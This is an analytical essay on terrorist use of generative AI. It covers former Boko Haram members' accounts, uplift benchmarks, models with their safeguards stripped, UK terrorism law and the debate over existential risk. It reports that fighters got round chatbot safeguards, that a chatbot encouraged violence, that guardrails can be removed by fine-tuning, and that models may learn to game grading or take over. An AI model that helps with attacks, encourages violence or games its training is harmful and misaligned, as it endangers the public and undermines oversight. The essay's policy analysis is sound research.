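The best evidence of AI use inside a terrorist organisation comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. She did 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-eastern Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from the group's two main factions, one of which is now Islamic State's West Africa Province. Both factions had used AI for help with weapons, planning, secrecy and reviewing past operations.

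Juelich told AFP that the use of AI went beyond a few curious commanders. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the groups had "dedicated units" working with AI and trained members to use chatbots. In Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), one former fighter explained the attraction: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." According to ADF Magazine, members used mainstream tools, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, and got round some of the safeguards.

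That remark describes uplift more precisely than any benchmark score, but it is one man's account, and former members may exaggerate or misremember. It is also hard to check whether a chatbot's advice worked.

Juelich's findings only partly fit Hadley's argument. He worries most about individuals who radicalise themselves, and he has written that terrorist organisations are not obviously quicker than anyone else to adopt technology. Her interviewees, however, describe two organisations that adopted it quickly and in an orderly way. These organisations used ordinary commercial chatbots, so her work supports his concern about weak guardrails but offers little support for his concern about models stripped of their safeguards.

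### Efficiency or transformation?

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued against alarm in their May 2026 article in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal. They hold that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They consider many of the predicted threats hypothetical, and say these come from imagining the worst case instead of looking at what terrorists have done. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple to use, and easy to get and adapt. Broekaert and Clarke similarly criticise the habit of treating violent extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology.

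This argument is strong because somebody who intends to drive into a crowd or attack people with a knife needs hardly any instruction. A more complicated attack requires materials, practice and secrecy. Good written advice helps with only part of this, so a plotter who saves a week of reading may still fail for the same reasons as before.

Sceptics also say the information is online anyway. Hadley responds by defining uplift as what a model adds to the material already available online. For the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism used software to run the equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person might find in a similar time, and graded the model's answer against it. On weapons of mass destruction and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. Nine gave what Hadley describes as accurate and usable instructions.

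This is a better response than pointing out that a chatbot answered, and it rebuts the crude version of the objection. But it only compares texts, whereas Hadley defines uplift as moving a person towards something they could not otherwise have done, or not as quickly or reliably. Nobody in the pilot attempted a task. A direct test would give some volunteers a search engine and others a model, set both groups a safe substitute task, and compare how far they got. The pilot's result also depends on how good the searches were, and a patient plotter may search for longer than the software did.

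An article for GNET, based on tests by the AI safety company Alice, offers a more persuasive reply. It accepts that the information is often online but argues that models supply the "bridge" between having it and acting on it. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions about what went wrong, which a manual cannot do. Alice sells protection against such misuse, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but Juelich's interviewees valued AI for much the same reason.

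Hadley also argues that a long conversation can encourage and help a would-be attacker in many small ways, by settling a doubt, correcting a mistake or taking the plan seriously, whereas sceptics imagine help as one decisive piece of information. This is plausible, particularly for an isolated teenager. In the test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, actively encouraged violence seven times. But so far the evidence for Hadley's hypothesis is a handful of alarming examples, and his own pilot provides none because every exchange ended after one answer.

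Hadley accepts nearly all of the sceptics' argument, including the claim that terrorists like cheap, simple and adaptable tools, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer has all of those qualities and is also unobserved, because it needs no account, leaves no company log and has no provider who could cut the user off. He calls it close to an ideal terrorist technology.

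Hadley is describing a frontier model, one of the most capable available, but at present no single model has all these advantages. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and is small enough to run privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and Hadley accepts that nobody could run it at home. He replies that somebody could host a version without guardrails in a permissive country and sell access. That might well happen, but customers would again have accounts with a provider who could watch them or cut them off. He also acknowledges that removing guardrails can make a model perform worse. A terrorist must therefore choose between a weaker model run privately and a stronger one on somebody else's machines. This choice will get easier as small models improve, so Hadley's argument is better as a forecast than as a description of 2026.

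Models without safeguards are widely available. In late September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models without censorship or safeguards on one popular model-sharing site. Yet its October research found no evidence that extremist organisations were using them, apart from one extremist chatbot. The Express Tribune's wording applies this finding to all the tested models, but that would contradict Tech Against Terrorism's own tracker, so the finding presumably covers only the models without safeguards.

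Private use leaves traces on the user's computer, which police routinely seize, even if it leaves none for researchers to find, as Hadley could argue. If stripped models are as attractive to terrorists as he believes, they should appear in court cases over the next few years. So far, the documented cases mostly involve people who got answers from ordinary chatbots.

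## What Hadley asks of companies and governments

Hadley addresses his requests to developers, firms that distribute open-weight models, and governments. Developers and governments already do some of what he asks, mostly to reduce the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but nobody has publicly adopted all of it.

### Testing before release

Hadley first asks developers to treat terrorism as its own safety category, instead of relying on reviews of other dangers to catch it. When Tech Against Terrorism launched its benchmark, it also asked developers to check whether a model's answer changes with the user's stated purpose, and to train models to refuse more than the most recognisable threats.

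Hadley wants tests to score a model's willingness and its uplift separately. Suppose one model agrees to 60% of dangerous requests but only 5% of its answers are useful, while another agrees to 5% and 60% of its answers are useful. Both give useful help on 3% of dangerous requests. But the first will become much more dangerous if its developer improves only its knowledge, whereas the second model's developer mainly has to find the few dangerous requests it still accepts.

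Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this testing, and they report on extremism in the safety documents they publish with new models. Those results would not satisfy Hadley, because they mainly show whether a model responds acceptably, not whether a bad answer is more useful than a web search. Tech Against Terrorism has offered developers its own list of terrorist uses. The list would probably help, but developers who trained their models on it could raise their benchmark scores faster than they made the models safer, and the organisation would be advising companies that it also ranks.

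Hadley also asks developers of open-weight models to test their guardrails by trying to remove them, and to publish the results. He thinks a competent team could do this in a few weeks, and wrote in July 2026 that he knew of no major release with such a test.

OpenAI had come close to this a year earlier. Before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained copies to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on biology and cyberattacks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even these copies were less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. This shows that a developer can run a test like Hadley's and publish it. But OpenAI based its decision to release the models on their limited capability, not on guardrails that could survive an attack, and the researchers tested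 the two subjects that Hadley says already get most of the attention.

### Duties for hosts and sellers of access

Hadley also wants to place duties on the companies between the developer and the user. These include inference providers, which run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access to them, and the sites that host model files. He singles out inference providers because they could make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale, but he does not say what they should check.

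Such checks would work best on the largest models, because running one requires a data centre, so there is usually a company that can carry them out. If a model is small enough to run on a private computer, the hosting site would have to check users before they download it. An inference provider in a permissive country could ignore the duty.

Hosting sites could delete every model they recognise as stripped of its safeguards, but researchers who study the danger need some of them. Tech Against Terrorism's own pilot used two that were available on mainstream sites. A site could restrict these models to vetted researchers, though it would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

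### Is this a ban on open-weight models?

Hadley says he is not asking for a ban on open-weight models. He points out that organisations choose them for their cost, privacy and control, and that countries without a leading laboratory can run them under their own laws. In 2025 he told CTC that government analysts who worry about leaking secrets can install Meta's Llama on a computer with no outside connection. No outsider can monitor such a model or take it away, which is why an intelligence agency values it and why Hadley fears models stripped of their safeguards.

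However, he accepts that a developer should perhaps restrict or cancel a release if the model is highly capable and its guardrails can be removed. He believes that every open-weight model's guardrails can probably be removed and that all frontier models will eventually know enough to help terrorists. If he is right about both, his rule would stop the open release of any frontier model until someone invents guardrails that cannot be removed, though he avoids saying so by leaving "high" capability undefined.

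One way to define it is to compare a new model with those already in circulation. If an equally capable stripped model is already online, another release adds little danger. OpenAI's researchers made this comparison for gpt-oss and found that it did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. Under such a rule, developers would withhold only models that were well ahead of the rest. The rule fits Hadley's definition of uplift, although he has not proposed it. Its weakness is that a series of releases, each adding little danger beyond the one before, can together add a lot.

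Hadley's preferred solution is for researchers to build refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would also destroy the abilities that make it useful. Until they succeed, his opposition to a ban is consistent for ordinary open-weight models but not for the most capable ones.

### Standards, tracking and money

Hadley argues that international standards should be agreed within months. He draws on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in June 2026 that AI was advancing too fast for policy made at the usual speed to keep up.

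The United States has put cyber capability first. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also required a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capability and deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". Separate agreements between the main laboratories and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These measures include the pre-release review Hadley asks for, but not a separate category for terrorism or the publication of results.

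Officials have a reason for secrecy, since attackers could use a detailed list of the dangerous questions that a model answers. They could still publish scores without the questions. The attack-planning test that the US Government Accountability Office released in November came closer to what Hadley wants, though it examined chatbots already on the market.

Industry has done less. GIFCT has a working group on AI, but membership of the forum is voluntary and its hash database does not address dangerous answers from AI models.

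Tech Against Terrorism also wants governments to treat the spread of stripped models as a major national-security concern and to track it. Its own count of repositories shows that tracking is feasible on public sites, but governments could not learn from such a count who downloads the files or what they do with them.

Finally, Hadley wants governments to take counterterrorism seriously again. In July 2025, shortly after the US State Department laid off about 1,350 people, he told CTC that governments and technology companies had "comprehensively defunded" counterterrorism, without giving a figure. He also blamed funders for paying for conflicting projects because they wanted something to announce, so a bigger budget spent the same way would not solve the problem he describes.

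### Jonathan Hall and the limits of terrorism law

Jonathan Hall, Britain's terrorism-law reviewer, examined generative AI in an annual report that the UK government published in July 2025. He considered it an "open question" how much practical help AI could give someone planning an attack. He wrote that any gains might be "incremental rather than dramatic" and would probably matter more to lone attackers than to groups. He was more worried about the use of AI to evade moderation, which he called "a clear and present danger", though he added that propagandists might not bother while unmoderated spaces were available.

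Hall knew of only one case anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed attack planning. Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle intending to kill the late Queen, had told a chatbot "girlfriend" of his purpose, and it encouraged him. Hadley's tracker counts something slightly different, but its cases show that Hall's account of the evidence is now out of date. Hall also suggested that fear of detection might deter terrorists from consulting chatbots until offline models were readily available. Hadley argues, in his discussion of stripped models, that they now are.

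Hall attributed the phrase "purely theoretical use cases" to people who think terrorists will use AI much as they use vans, and who see no reason to legislate for such cases. He found their argument plausible, but weighed it against Parliament's slow response to the internet. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'* presented the phrase as Hall's own verdict.

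Most of Hall's analysis concerns who should be liable. It is already illegal to build a model with the intent of helping others commit terrorism, and ordinarily illegal to possess one specially adapted to give attack instructions. But Hall thought a developer who releases a general-purpose model with weak guardrails is too remote from any attack to be liable, like a knife manufacturer. He took the same view of people who remove guardrails, unless they do it specifically to produce terrorist content. Many people who publish models with the guardrails removed would therefore commit no terrorism offence. Hall suggested online safety duties instead for sites that host general-purpose models. Those duties are a better legal basis for Hadley's proposals than terrorism charges.

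Hall is nevertheless wary of extending counterterrorism duties to the public. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) questioned a law that requires venues holding 200 people or more to prepare for attacks. Hosts of models stripped of their safeguards have weaker grounds to object than a village hall would, because they distribute the models that help terrorists.

Hall did find a gap in the law. If a chatbot privately encourages a lone user to commit terrorism, no human has published anything to another, so terrorism law does not apply unless the user begins preparing an attack or obtains instructional material. Hall considered an offence, modelled on the law against hacking tools, of making or supplying a program designed for terrorist purposes. But prosecutors would struggle to prove a purpose that narrow, so he preferred to target programs specifically designed to stir up hatred on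 grounds of race, religion or sexuality.

Hall thought AI might eventually have its greatest effect through general disinformation. False stories about governments or minorities can increase hostility, which may sometimes lead to violence. But he saw "no role for terrorism legislation", because the link between any particular falsehood and a later attack is too indirect. His wider argument was about free expression. The man who murdered a worshipper near Finsbury Park Mosque in 2017 had become obsessed with a BBC programme about grooming gangs, and nobody thinks the BBC should have been liable. Some cases fall under other laws, such as those against stirring up racial hatred or interfering on behalf of a foreign power.

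The government replied in December 2025 in *Response to the 2023 annual report*. Home secretary Mahmood (2025) agreed that existing law generally covered AI intended for terrorism, acknowledged the difficulty with developers, and promised to consider Hall's recommendation as part of wider AI legislation.

Parliament has since changed the law, though mainly to address other harms. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Online Safety Act covered some chatbots, but not those that draw only on their own model and do not let users share content. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers extend the rules to these chatbots. Ministers can impose duties concerning illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or assist priority offences, which include terrorism.

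The power has no effect until ministers make regulations, and Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes the Act as only laying the groundwork. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) notes that companies that break the online safety rules can face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue. Because the power concerns internet services, it could cover a company selling access to a model stripped of its safeguards, but not a copy on a user's own computer.

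Parliament adopted something like Hall's tool offence for a different crime. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. In August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the section for England and Wales as not yet in force. The House of Lords also voted in March to criminalise the supply of chatbots that produce certain content. Ministers preferred regulation, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). Osborne Clarke lists no chatbot supply offence in the final Act, though other lawyers have described one.

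### Rights, removal and privacy

Hadley told CTC that human rights in counterterrorism were "not a nice-to-have". He regards respecting them as both an ethical duty and good strategy, because terrorists want democracies to abandon their own standards. His focus on designated organisations is partly meant to protect these rights.

But his analysts adopt the judgement of whichever government drew up the list. Britain banned the Islamist group Hizb ut-Tahrir in January 2024 for promoting terrorism rather than committing it. Hall called the law arguably too broad, because it applies even if such a group did not know its praise might encourage anyone and there is no evidence that it did. Lists also go out of date. Until recently Britain treated the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham as an alias of al-Qaeda, and the group's former leader now governs Syria.

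Designation lists can be biased as well. BSR, a consultancy that assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights in 2021, warned that reliance on the UN's list had led to a disproportionate focus on Islamist material. Hadley partly addresses this criticism by tracking far-right groups, but he can include only groups that governments have listed. Listing still has practical value. Hall reported that Tech Against Terrorism expected Britain's ban on Terrorgram, an online far-right network, to have a "material impact" on whether platforms removed its content.

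Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, argued in WIRED in 2019 that shared databases could spread one company's mistake to many others, with no way for outsiders to check it. GIFCT's rule that a human should review a match reduces that danger, but a hurried reviewer may simply trust the label.

Removal can also destroy evidence. In *"Video Unavailable"* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 online items cited in its reports and found that 619, about 11%, had disappeared, though platforms had not necessarily removed them all as terrorist content. The TCAP saves a copy before it sends an alert, which works well for material that Hadley's analysts find. It does not help with a video that a platform's software blocks before any investigator sees it.

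Short legal deadlines can make wrongful removal more likely. The EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation gives platforms one hour to obey a removal order. In its *Online Regulation Series* handbook (2021), Tech Against Terrorism criticised short deadlines because small platforms struggle to meet them and may delete lawful posts to be safe. It later ran an EU-funded project to help small platforms comply.

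Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal terrorist content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, has begun checking how they do it. According to its *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026), X has submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content. In his 2025 report, Hall doubted that moderators could apply British terrorism law accurately, since they would have to infer a poster's state of mind. He expected platforms instead to remove most such posts under their own rules, such as those on violence.

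Hadley is less patient with privacy law. He complained to CTC that the law can treat looking at somebody's social media profile as surveillance, like an officer watching them in their garden. He thinks fear of such rules makes officials timid about AI and about open-source intelligence, which is information anyone can find or buy. But surveillance law protects privacy, one of the freedoms he wants counterterrorism to respect, and he did not say which safeguards he would remove. He also said that America lacks the European and British laws he had in mind, yet he thinks governments in general are far behind. So his other explanations, a shortage of money and imagination, may matter more.

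### The argument over existential risk

Hadley argues that AI safety money goes mainly to scenarios in which a system escapes human control, and that too little goes to preventing fraud, child abuse and AI assistance to violent people. He accepts that research on catastrophe is legitimate, but he considers such outcomes very unlikely and thinks it much more likely that somebody will strip the safeguards from a frontier open-weight model.

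This comparison is uneven because stripping a model is not itself a disaster, so the comparison should be with the harm that stripped models cause. Hadley also leaves out severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, compared with about 70 deaths linked to AI in his tracker. A low probability is therefore not enough to make his case, though this calculation does not settle how to spend money, since nobody knows the true probability and a grant is useful only if it reduces the danger. Hadley gives no breakdown of spending to support his claim about neglect.

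Some experts disagree that the probability is low. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If he is right, Hadley has misjudged which danger is more urgent. Christiano's forecast is one expert's judgement, but Hadley gives no calculation to support his own.

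Hadley also sees the companies' position as inconsistent. He wrote in July 2026 that if they believed their warnings, they would stop or agree to slow down, but that they proposed neither. That criticism was out of date by September, when Amodei called for a slowdown with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and giving the government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Hadley had suggested that competition might be overriding the companies' fears, and their request for rules that bind everyone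 fits that explanation. Compulsory outside testing could give Hadley much of what he wants from developers, if the law required it to cover terrorism.

Hadley is less convincing when he says that the AI safety community has largely ignored the problem of removable guardrails. FAR.AI, which worked with Waterloo on defeating such guardrails, belongs to that community. So does the Center for AI Safety, best known for a public warning about extinction, whose researchers contributed to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues. Other researchers later found ways around the paper's method, so Hadley is right that nobody has solved the problem, but some of the people he accuses of ignoring it are trying to solve it.
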